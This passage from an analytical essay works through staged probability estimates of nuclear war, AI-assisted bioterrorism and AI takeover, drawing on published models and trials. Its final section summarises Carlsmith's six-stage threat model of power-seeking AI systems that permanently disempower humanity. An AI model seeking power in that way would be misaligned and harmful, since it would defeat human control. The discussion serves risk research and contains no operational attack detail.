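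P(catastrophe) = Σ P(cause) × P(stage 1 given cause) × P(stage 2 given cause and stage 1) × …

The crisis and calm branches of the false alarm model work this way, as does the correct calculation for weak and strong actors. Splitting the population is usually the best treatment when it is mixed. But the two-type example needs eleven numbers instead of five if the pass rates differ by stage, and the result depends heavily on the share of strong actors, which is the hardest number to find. If that share is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the answer falls almost tenfold. Splitting can also go too far. The National Academies warn that each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, and that analysts have to group scenarios into descriptions simple enough to analyse.

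When uncertainty is correlated across stages, the analyst can sample the shared cause first. Each run of the simulation draws a value for, say, how controllable nuclear escalation is, then sets every stage that depends on it. If someone gives even odds that Hellman's last two stages depend on the same unknown fact, the two stages get the same value in half of the runs and separately drawn values in the other half. The 90 percent interval is then about 0.04 to 0.43 percent a year, with a mean of 0.19 percent.

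The even odds in that example are a guess, and critics can attack them. Drawing every stage independently is also a guess, because it sets the strength of the link at zero, but readers are less likely to notice it. The placement of the shared cause in the simulation also matters. If the cause is an unknown fact about the world, it should vary from run to run. If it is a real difference between actors, every run should include both kinds of actor and average over them. Drawing a single type for all actors in each run would reduce the chance that at least one of 1,000 actors succeeds from near certainty to the 2 percent calculated earlier.

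When nobody knows how the stages are linked, analysts can still report the Fréchet bounds, which hold under any dependence. For stages with overall probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that all of them happen is at most the smallest of those probabilities. It is at least p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or zero if that value is negative.

For the nuclear plant whose grid power, generators and pumps fail in 10, 2 and 2 percent of years, the bounds are 0 and 2 percent, and the true figure was 1 percent. For the mixed population they are 0 and 10.8 percent, a range too wide to be very useful. The bounds are more informative when every stage is likely. Five stages that each have an overall probability of 90 percent give a range of 50 to 90 percent, and multiplying them as if they were independent gives 59 percent.

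The same approach works for correlated uncertainty. With Hellman's two stages at 10 to 50 percent each, the widest 90 percent interval that any relationship between them can produce is about 0.024 to 0.48 percent a year. That is only slightly wider than the interval for stages that rise and fall together, so an analyst could publish it without defending any assumption about how the two uncertainties are related.

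## Allowing for missing paths and a wrong model

Handling the links between stages correctly improves the estimate for one particular chain. The estimate can still be badly wrong if the catastrophe can happen in a way the chain leaves out, or if the chain misdescribes how such events unfold. A range built only from stage probabilities does not allow for either kind of model error.

Leaving out routes biases the estimate of total risk downward. A chain for a single route, such as Hellman's, gives only a lower bound on the total, provided its stage values aren't too high. A lower bound is enough for some decisions. Hellman gives the example of a society that will accept at most a 0.0001 percent risk of nuclear war a year. A lower bound of 0.001 percent would already require it to act. But even a very small lower bound can't show that a risk is acceptable, because the total could be higher.

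### Fourteen ways to start a nuclear war

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to list every important route, for all nuclear-armed states. Their fault tree has two main branches. In one, a state faces some threat short of a nuclear attack and knowingly strikes first. In the other, a state wrongly believes that another state has already attacked it with nuclear weapons, and launches what it thinks is retaliation. The total is the sum of the branches:

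wars per year = (threats per year × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (false beliefs per year × chance that a false belief leads to a launch)

The branches divide into 14 scenarios, and Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents to go with them.

| Scenario | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct conventional war, intentional escalation | 11 | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
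| Direct conventional war, inadvertent escalation | 2 | Israeli teams assemble bombs, apparently without orders, 1967 |
| Proxy war, intentional escalation | 9 | Korean War |
| Proxy war, inadvertent escalation | 0 | |
| Crisis, intentional escalation | 9 | Berlin, 1961 |
| Crisis, inadvertent escalation | 3 | Soviet submarine near Cuba, 1962 |
| Unauthorised detonation | 4 | Coup attempt in Moscow, 1991 |
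| Detonation of a weapon built by a non-state group | 4 | Aum Shinrikyo buys a ranch to mine uranium, 1992 |
| Accidental detonation on home soil | 3 | Bombs fall on North Carolina, 1961 |
| Accidental detonation on foreign soil | 0 | |
| False alarm from a military exercise | 3 | NATO's Able Archer exercise, 1983 |
| False alarm from a nonmilitary event | 7 | Norwegian rocket, 1995 |
| False alarm from human error | 3 | Training tape loaded at NORAD, 1979 |
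| False alarm from an equipment fault | 2 | Faulty computer chip, 1980 |

Hellman's 2008 chain covers only crises between the United States and Russia like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The 2013 model covers the same two countries, but only false alarms and terrorist explosions. Neither has a branch for a conventional war that begins without such a crisis and later turns nuclear. Yet the four rows for conventional war contain 22 of the 60 incidents, including the only nuclear war so far, in 1945.

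Both chains also leave out every other pair of countries. The National Academies describe plausible routes to war between the United States and China, the United States and North Korea, and India and Pakistan. India and Pakistan have fought four wars, and in March 2022 a malfunction during maintenance launched an Indian missile into Pakistan.

Adding up the rows takes care because the routes overlap. Five of the 60 incidents, spread over three rows, come from the Cuban missile crisis. If each had carried an independent 10 percent chance of war, the chance of at least one war would be 41 percent, not the 50 percent that adding them gives. Tension between countries raises the risk on many routes at once, so the total risk also varies more from year to year than a sum of average rates suggests.

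A route can carry risk even if its row is empty. One of the two empty rows may be empty only because Baum and colleagues list the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed American bomber near Thule as an accident on home soil. Thule is in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark.

### Why 60 incidents don't give a probability

Baum and colleagues built the model but declined to put numbers into it. They write that doing so would take "considerable guesswork" and that the result would probably be quite mistaken.

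They reject estimating the annual probability of nuclear war by dividing one war by 72 years of nuclear weapons. In 1945 only one country had the bomb, so nobody could retaliate with one. The risk in any year depends on that year's politics, and several incidents might easily have ended differently. A severe enough second nuclear war would also have left nobody alive to make the estimate.

Incidents that stopped short of war give far more data, but an analyst who uses them has to judge how close each one came. Historians disagree even about whether any came close. Baum and colleagues cite a 2014 study which argues that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, and a 2017 study which argues that none has since the Second World War. The submarine incident that Hellman relies on is also disputed. The boat's communications officer later said the crew were never close to firing the nuclear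 torpedo intentionally.

The estimated risk of nuclear war rises in proportion to the chance that each incident would have led to one, and historians can't agree on that chance. Leaving out 1945, the list has 59 incidents in 72 years. By a rough calculation, if each carried a 0.1 percent chance of nuclear war, the average risk was about 0.08 percent a year. At 1 percent each, it was 0.8 percent a year. At 10 percent each, it was 8 percent a year, though the world would then have had only a 0.2 percent chance of getting through all 59 without a nuclear war.

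The number of incidents is also uncertain. Baum and colleagues think they found a larger share of the conventional wars than of the incidents related to nuclear terrorism. They list only one uranium theft, in Ukraine, but note that an international database contains at least 714 cases of lost or stolen nuclear material.

They don't regard the task as hopeless, and they call for later work to estimate every input from historical data and expert judgment. Even without those estimates, they conclude that 11 of the 14 scenarios involve some kind of mistake, either escalation that nobody intended or a false belief about an attack. Deterrence should work best against the other three.

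### Averaging in the chance that the analysis is wrong

Even a complete list of routes can rest on a mistaken account of them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the probability on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is:

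P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The total probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The same correction applies to the top of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's Model 2, which put the risk of extinction from laboratory pandemics at 8 in 10 million a year. Take a 1 percent chance that the model is flawed, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year if it is:

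0.99 × 0.0000008 + 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.0000018

The total is 1.8 in a million, more than double the original figure, and over half of it comes from the 1 percent of cases in which the model is wrong. Other assumptions give very different totals.

| Chance that the model is flawed | Total if the flawed-case risk is 1 in 100,000 | Total if it is 1 in 10,000 | Total if it is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
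| 1% | 0.9 in a million | 1.8 in a million | 11 in a million |
| 10% | 1.7 in a million | 11 in a million | 101 in a million |

The correction narrows the range without adding any information. Under the assumptions of the worked example, the bottom of Model 2's range rises from 1.6 in 100 million to 1.02 in a million. The top was 50 times the bottom and is now less than twice the bottom, because the same two guesses make up most of the total at both ends. Giving those guesses ranges that reflect their uncertainty would widen the result again.

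The correction hardly matters for larger risks. The 2013 false alarm model has a mean of 2 percent a year. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model is flawed, and the true risk would then be 10 percent a year, the total is 2.08 percent a year.

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues start from retractions in biomedical journals. One statistical analysis suggests that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Audits of working spreadsheets have found errors in about 88 percent of them. Not every error matters, as Lipsitch and Inglesby's harmless slip showed.

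Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. Their example of a model error is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers used sound physics but neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

Assuming only a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw in Model 2 is very generous, given the large errors that Millett and Snyder-Beattie allow for. In physics, the gap between an estimated probability and the chance that the estimate is flawed can be far greater. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, but no one could be that confident of having made no mistake.

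One objection is that an unknown flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for risks in general, but when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that some chance of a flaw always remains, so no argument could be reassuring. They reply that using several independent arguments reduces the chance that all of them are flawed. If two arguments each have a 1 percent chance of a flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Two pandemic models that use the same guessed extinction factor would not be independent.

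They also apply the correction to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in 10 million.

The weak point is the number chosen for the risk in the flawed case. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be for the collider, and an analyst who picks a large enough number can make any reassuring estimate alarming. One way to limit this freedom is to use an estimate of the same risk made by a different method. For engineered pandemics, the 2008 conference survey's 2 percent by 2100 is roughly 1 in 5,000 a year, so 1 in 10,000 is not excessive (the pandemic models in that one paper differ by a factor of up to 12,500).

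### Fifty-one years without an inadvertent war

A finished estimate can also face the historical record. Barrett and colleagues asked which annual probabilities of inadvertent war would make the clean record from 1975 to 2012 too surprising to believe. Setting the chance of n clean years, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5 percent gives the highest probability that the record doesn't reject at 95 percent confidence:

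u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 37 years, the upper limit u is about 8 percent a year. The authors' mean of 2 percent is well within that limit, but so is almost every figure anyone has proposed. They concede that many readers will think even 8 percent is too high a limit to be much of a test of the model's validity.

Extending the record to 2026 makes it 51 years and lowers the limit to 5.7 percent.

| Annual probability | Where it falls in the 2013 results | Chance of 37 clean years | Chance of 51 clean years |
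|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Bottom of the 90 percent interval | 99% | 99% |
| 0.9% | Median | 72% | 63% |
| 2% | Mean | 47% | 36% |
| 7% | Top of the 90 percent interval | 7% | 2% |

Unlike the shorter record, the longer one is enough to reject the top of the published interval, but it still can't distinguish between the remaining values. Fifty-one clean years are less than three times as likely at an annual risk of 0.02 percent as at 2 percent, even though the second risk is a hundred times the first. The clean record would have to last until about 2123 for the limit to fall to 2 percent, and until about 2273 for it to fall to 1 percent. These calculations assume that the risk has been constant and that the warning systems of 1975 are still a fair guide to today's.

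The record is better used to reweight the possible values than to accept or reject them. Someone who began with equal credence in 0.02, 0.9 and 7 percent would have had a mean of 2.6 percent. After 51 years without a nuclear war, their credence in the 7 percent figure would fall to 1.5 percent and the mean to about 0.5 percent. However, an analyst can't simply do this to the 2013 results, because that model already uses the absence of any American attack conference since 1975, and some of the evidence would count twice.

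The survivor objection is that people can only carry out this check in a world where no war has killed everyone. Its strength depends on how deadly the war would be. At a risk of 10 percent a year, the chance of 51 clean years is about 0.5 percent. If half of such wars left survivors to check the record, 0.9 percent of observers would see a clean one, which is still strong evidence against so high a risk. If only one war in 100 left survivors, 32 percent of observers would see a clean record. If no war left survivors, every observer would see a clean record whatever the risk, so it would not be evidence about the risk.

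The objection is therefore fairly weak for nuclear war, at least if *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) is right that no credible scenario leaves nobody to repopulate the earth. But it is decisive for extinction, so humanity's survival so far can't by itself show that extinction is unlikely.

Physicists relied on a flawed argument that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven was safe. Before it opened, safety analysts argued that natural collisions in space had never destroyed the Earth or the visible stars. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that any surviving observers would find their own planet and stars intact, even in a universe where such disasters were common. Ord and colleagues note that the collider had already run for five years by then. The corrected argument, which uses a model of when planets form, supported the original conclusion by putting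 the risk below one in a trillion a year, but nobody had known beforehand that it would.

### What the National Academies concluded

In 2008 Hellman proposed that leading scientific and engineering bodies estimate how often nuclear deterrence will fail. Scouras (2021) recounts in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* that this proposal eventually led Congress to order a study from the National Academies. Scouras sat on the study committee, which reported in 2023 and 2024.

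In its 2023 report, the National Academies committee did not estimate the risk of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. It found a "fundamental lack of direct evidence" about both. The possible scenarios are numerous and depend on one another, and for some parts of the problem expert opinion is often the only evidence available. The committee still saw value in risk analysis for specific problems, and concluded that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful to a decision maker than an absolute figure.

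According to the National Academies' 2024 report, a reliable analysis must include a realistic and "in principle complete" description of all the ways to reach the outcome. No single chain can meet that standard. The committee thinks much of the benefit comes from doing the analysis, because analysts and officials have to list the outcomes, the pathways and their assumptions together.

Probabilistic methods have a good record on hardware. The National Academies recount that engineers used them to assess the safety systems of American nuclear weapons. One requirement was that if the explosive went off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT could be no more than one in a million. But few assessments looked closely at how a weapons accident during a crisis might lead to war. The committee's incomplete list of current government methods suggests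 that agencies still make little use of probabilistic methods to study how a nuclear war might start. They assess that risk mostly through intelligence, war games and studies of how adversaries decide. Probabilistic risk analysis appears by name only in the list for nuclear terrorism.

In his comments to the committee in September 2020, before either report, Hellman urged it to establish how large the risk is and what level is acceptable, and only then to consider remedies. He argued that a step that would be dangerous if the risk were 0.0001 percent a year might be highly desirable if the risk were 1 percent.

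Each position is right about a different kind of decision. Relative figures are enough to choose between two ways of reducing false alarms, but they fail when a remedy lowers the risk on one route and raises it on another that the model leaves out. Barrett and colleagues calculated that if both countries took their missiles off alert half the time, at moments the other side couldn't detect, the median risk of inadvertent war would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 percent a year. Their model has no branch for deliberate attack, so it can't show whether weaker deterrence would cancel the gain. Settling that would require estimates of the risk on both routes, at least relative to each other. Deciding how much to spend on nuclear risk as a whole requires an absolute figure.

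### Is a rough number better than none?

In his 2021 chapter, Hellman argues that a reasonable model is a much better guide to nuclear strategy than a guess or a gut reaction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risk from AI to the last *Challenger* launch, argues more generally that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert opinion. It argues that they have no alternative when they can't avoid a choice, because doing nothing is also a choice.

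Policy already relies on unstated estimates. Scouras observes that the cases for missile defence and for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals both depend on the judgment that deterrence is unreliable, which usually rests on intuition. The Doomsday Clock, the best-known public measure of the danger, has no defined scale, so nobody knows whether five minutes to midnight means twice the risk of ten. Scouras points out that the Cuban missile crisis happened while the clock showed the danger falling, and that the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow happened while it showed the lowest danger ever.

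He also doubts the numbers, describing assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war as largely intuitive and ranging from zero to certainty. In Senator Lugar's 2005 survey, only 18 of 79 respondents gave the most popular answer, so most of the experts must have been wrong. People also seem to favor 1 percent and 50 percent, which suggests that intuition gives only rough estimates here.

Another doubt is whether anyone has tested these methods on rare events, a question that Peter Scoblic and a co-author put to the London forecasters. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes that argument about forecasts of human extinction from AI, but grants that concrete evidence may come too late. Publishing a weak number can also do harm. The National Academies warn that how analysts present risk information strongly affects how people use it, and a figure like 8 in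 10 million looks far more exact than the guess it is based on.

The case for a staged estimate is strongest when its stages are published with it. Scouras compares two quantitative estimates of nuclear terrorism. Matthew Bunn put the chance of an attack at 29 percent within a decade, and John Mueller put the chance of success below one in a million per attempt. Scouras finds the gap discouraging for anyone hoping for a consensus from analysis, but values knowing the basis of each estimate. For Mueller's figure to produce Bunn's, terrorists would have to make more than 340,000 attempts in ten years. Bunn and Mueller must therefore disagree about how hard it is to succeed, not just about how often terrorists will try, and a reader can look for evidence on that difficulty.

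## Stage estimates of AI-assisted biological attack

AI companies test whether their models can help people with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. Such a test covers only one stage of an attack, so estimating the probability of catastrophe also requires values for the other stages. Righetti (2025) provides values for every stage in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. He concludes that, without added safeguards, AI systems able to pass two specified tests would raise the annual probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 percent (90 percent interval 0.02 to 1.4) to about 1 percent (0.15 to 13).

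A lone attacker here means an individual or a group of up to five who take no direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths within three years. Righetti leaves out state programmes and larger groups, and suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from such AI. Like Hellman's, this lower bound holds only if the stage values aren't too high.

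### Six factors and three kinds of people

The model multiplies six factors for each of three groups and adds the results. The table shows the values without AI help, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. Science graduates are people whose highest relevant qualification is a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

| Factor | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Everyone else |
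|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Could succeed in a laboratory | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Could also succeed outside it | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| A release becomes an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | same | same |
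| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | same | same |

For the PhDs, 150,000 × 20 percent × 65 percent gives 19,500 people who could carry out an attack. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year and a 20 percent chance of an epidemic per attempt, the annual risk from this group is 0.12 percent. The same calculation gives 0.03 percent for science graduates and 0.005 percent for everyone else. The total of 0.15 percent matches the published median. PhDs therefore account for about three quarters of the risk without AI, though they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model.

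### Where the values come from

The best supported factors are the number of people, which is scaled up to the world from American statistics on degrees and wealth, and the death toll, which is based on natural pandemics.

For the laboratory stage, Righetti first estimates how long attackers would keep trying. He uses the planning times of past terrorist plots and a survey of experts, with data on diets and gym memberships as a rough check. Of those who put in a month of effort, he expects 32 percent to reach three months, 16 percent to reach six and 8 percent to reach twelve. The median survey answers put a science graduate's chance of success at 0.8 percent after three months, 3.5 percent after six and 7 percent after twelve. Weighting each chance by the share of people who stop at that point gives:

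16% × 0.8% + 8% × 3.5% + 8% × 7% ≈ 1%

More than half of that 1 percent comes from the few who persist for at least a year. This accounts for a mixed population within a single stage, unlike most of the nuclear and laboratory estimates.

He also tries assuming a 3 percent error rate at each of 14 difficult steps, which gives a 65 percent chance of completing them all. He warns that this is too low, because someone who has completed ten steps is probably more skilled than average and less likely to fail the eleventh. The same objection applies to *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), which scores AI-written instructions by treating every step as an independent random trial.

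The stage outside the laboratory covers getting materials and avoiding the police. In one database of terrorist plots, 10 of 48 individuals who sought a biological weapon obtained one. Several reviewers told Righetti that the probability for this stage had to be conditional on success in the laboratory, because people who had already succeeded there would be unusually capable. He agreed, and raised the probability by judgment instead of adding a correlation to the model.

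His report is inconsistent about the size of that adjustment. The text says that he raised the value for graduates from about 20 percent to 50 percent, but the detailed tables use 26 percent and the summary uses 33 percent. (Some tables also label these figures as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, which is the reverse of what they are.)

The attempt rate is the hardest to estimate. Past cases suggest about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year, and the rate of known plots against American presidents suggests about 0.1. Some survey answers were as high as 100, which Righetti thinks may reflect a misreading of the question. For the chance of an epidemic, he multiplied rough values of 40, 50 and 80 percent to get 16 percent, then rounded up to 20. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts for this estimate and publishes less of the reasoning because it is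 sensitive.

### From input ranges to a 90 percent interval

Every factor has a range, and Righetti combined the ranges by sampling, with 100,000 runs. The resulting interval spans a factor of 70. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together would have given a range too wide to be useful, from 0.000003 to 0.44 epidemics a year, a factor of about 150,000.

The report's central figures are medians, including those it calls expected deaths. These are 2,000 a year without AI help and 14,000 with it, and the report values the difference of 12,000 at about $100 billion. But an expected number of deaths is a mean, which is well above the median here because the results are heavily skewed. Lognormal curves fitted to the published intervals put the means at about four times the medians, which makes the increase roughly 50,000 deaths a year, worth over $400 billion. The medians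 of the fitted curves are fairly close to the published ones, so the fit is less misleading here than it was for the false alarm model. Using the mean would strengthen Righetti's argument that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### What changes when AI helps

The scenario assumes that AI has passed two tests. In a randomized trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can complete a full laboratory procedure within three months by 10 percentage points. In a separate study, graduates write attack plans with its help, and judges rate the plans as satisfactory.

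Only the change in the graduates' laboratory success comes directly from a test result; the others are Righetti's judgments about indirect effects. Applying the changes one at a time to the central values shows how much each contributes.

| Change, added to those above it | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
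| PhDs' success doubles to 40%, everyone else's rises to 1% | 0.68% |
| Attempts double among graduates and everyone else | 1.13% |

The last row is close to the published 1.05 percent. The measured change triples the risk, and the judgments more than double it again.

The success rate outside the laboratory stays the same, although one of the two tests covers that stage. Without AI, the few graduates who get through the laboratory stage are unusually able. With AI, many ordinary graduates would also get through, which should lower the success rate at the next stage. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning raises it again by about the same amount. This treats selection carefully, but the same value would be too high for an AI that passed only the laboratory test. The choice between 26 and 50 percent also matters much more with AI than without it. At 50 percent, the risk rises only to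 0.19 percent without AI, but to almost 2 percent with AI.

The jump from 1 to 11 percent looks too large for what the trial would measure. The 1 percent figure allows for most attackers giving up early, but the trial's result wouldn't, because participants are paid to attend for three months. If AI raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points for everyone who lasts at least three months, the formula above gives about 4 percent for graduates as a whole, and the total falls from 1.13 to 0.7 percent. The true figure could be higher if early progress persuades more people to keep going.

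### Do attempts rise along with success?

An attacker who expects a 20 percent chance of success after three months is more likely to try than one who expects a 1 percent chance after a year. Righetti allows for this by doubling the attempt rate for people without a PhD, but gives no range for that increase. The AI scenario would give 0.68 percent a year if attempts stayed the same, and 4.7 percent if they rose tenfold.

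He also finds that the two rates interact. Raising only graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 percent leaves annual deaths below 10,000, and raising only their attempt rate to one per million leaves them below 33,000, but raising both brings them above 100,000. He warns that ignoring such interactions could make an estimate far too low.

The model still does not formally link the attempt rate to the success rate. If attackers find the laboratory work easier than expected, more of them will probably try, so runs with a high success rate should tend to have a high attempt rate. For graduates without AI help, if the two rates are independent and lognormally distributed, the 90 percent interval for their product spans a factor of about 365. If the rates rise and fall together, the interval spans a factor of 4,000 and the mean is nearly five times as high.

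*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) separately estimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step and the damage, first without AI and then with an AI that has a given test score. One score can change several factors, so their central values can move together. This captures only part of the dependence between factors, because the remaining uncertainty about how much a given score helps can also be correlated across them. For example, if AI is equally likely to multiply both attempts and the chance of success by five or to change neither, the combined multiplier averages 13, but multiplying the two separate averages gives nine.

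Building on that work, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model cyberattacks as attempts × chance of success × harm. AI raises the number of attempts and, on several routes, the chance of success. They acknowledge that they ignore correlation between stages and use the same stage probabilities for every type of attacker, so their model can miss correlated uncertainty and the effect of a few very capable actors. They applied the same structure to biological attacks but judged the evidence too limited to support a numerical estimate.

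### Asking experts for the total

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters to estimate the conditional risk directly. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI had several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

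That fivefold increase resembles Righetti's sevenfold one, but the survey covered every kind of human-caused epidemic, and its conditions differed from his two tests. The results also aren't independent, because he used answers from the same survey to set several of his stages. The medians also don't show how widely respondents disagreed about those stages. On laboratory success, even the middle part of the range of answers spanned several powers of ten.

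Six experts and five superforecasters also reviewed his model. Their median estimates were 0.1 percent a year without AI and 0.6 percent with it. They had read a draft containing his numbers, so anchoring may explain some of the agreement. The group's interval for the AI scenario, 0.1 to 3.3 percent, runs from the median of the reviewers' low ends to the median of their high ends. It therefore reflects how unsure a typical reviewer was but not how much the reviewers disagreed, and on some stages their individual intervals did not overlap.

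### What a trial with 153 novices adds

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the laboratory stage by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked for eight weeks on separate tasks that together resemble the procedure in the GovAI model. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

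The difference is not statistically significant. A standard calculation from those counts gives a 95 percent interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points for the effect of AI. The 10-point increase in the GovAI scenario is outside that interval. This is decent evidence that mid-2025 models had not passed that test, though the trial was shorter and its tasks simpler than in the scenario. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, and with so few successes they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

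To see what this does to the total, let u be the factor by which AI multiplies laboratory success among people without a PhD, and r the factor by which it multiplies their attempts. With the central values of the GovAI model, the annual probability of an epidemic is:

0.117% + 0.036% × u × r

| Laboratory success multiplied by | Attempts unchanged | Attempts doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0.15% | 0.19% |
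| 1.4 (pooled estimate) | 0.17% | 0.22% |
| 2.62 (top of its interval) | 0.21% | 0.31% |
| 5 | 0.30% | 0.48% |
| 11 | 0.52% | 0.92% |

Even the top of the trial's interval raises the total by less than half if the number of attempts stays the same. Readers who thought mid-2025 models were already making novices ten times as successful should therefore lower their estimates a lot, while those who expected a modest effect should hardly change theirs. The trial provides little evidence about the 0.117 percent that comes from people with PhDs, because it didn't include them.

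Forecasters responded in much the same way. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was a 12 percent success rate without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

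The forecasters also said that if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without, their median estimate of outbreak risk would roughly double. The formula gives the same doubling for a fivefold effect if attempts don't change, although the forecasters' question included accidents. A quarter of their first estimates of outbreak risk were at or below 0.005 percent, and a quarter were at or above 1 percent. The range narrowed in the second survey, but by then they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results.

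### Why the trial doesn't settle the stage for later models

Newer models have since replaced those in the trial. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, notes in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. He proposes a new trial about every six months.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because users will change as well as models. More practised users, or software that automates part of the work, could get more out of the same model. The trial tested novices who had four hours of training, and 40 percent of those with AI access never uploaded an image, though a model can use pictures to diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

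The forecasters expected slow progress, with median predictions for the AI group of 7 percent if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. But Parry and colleagues point out that AI has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks. An analyst using the GovAI model today should give the laboratory stage a range that includes both the 2025 result and a much larger effect, and assume a higher attempt rate when the effect is larger.

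Trials with novices also leave out PhDs, who contribute most to the model's estimate without AI. Doubling PhDs' laboratory success would add as much to the total as roughly quadrupling everyone else's. METR's post calls for pilot studies of how much AI helps experts, but warns these will be harder to run because expert teams are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

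## Rebuilding a staged estimate of AI takeover

Righetti could compare one stage of his estimate with a laboratory trial, but nobody can run a trial of an AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity. Staged estimates of takeover therefore rely almost entirely on judgment. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith splits the path to catastrophe into six stages and puts its probability by 2070 at about 5 percent.

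His chain concerns what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. In the table, "misaligned" means that a system would seek power in ways nobody intended.

| Stage, by 2070 | Value | Carlsmith's main reasons | Running product |
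|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Forecasts of AI progress and expert opinion | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning helps with many tasks, though specialised tools might do instead | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training rewards behaviour without directly controlling objectives, but tests may reveal problems | 21% |
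| 4. Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Some developers will be careless, but early incidents may prompt a response | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | The world might still correct the problem, though things would look dire | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He thinks the loss of control would very probably ruin humanity's future | 5.1% |

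Stage six is separate because someone might think that a future run by AI could still be a good one.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent. The note announcing the change gives no new stage values, so readers can't tell which ones he changed. Small changes would have been enough, since raising stages three to five by about a quarter each, to 50, 82 and 50 percent, doubles the total.

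### Where the range of 1 to 40 percent comes from

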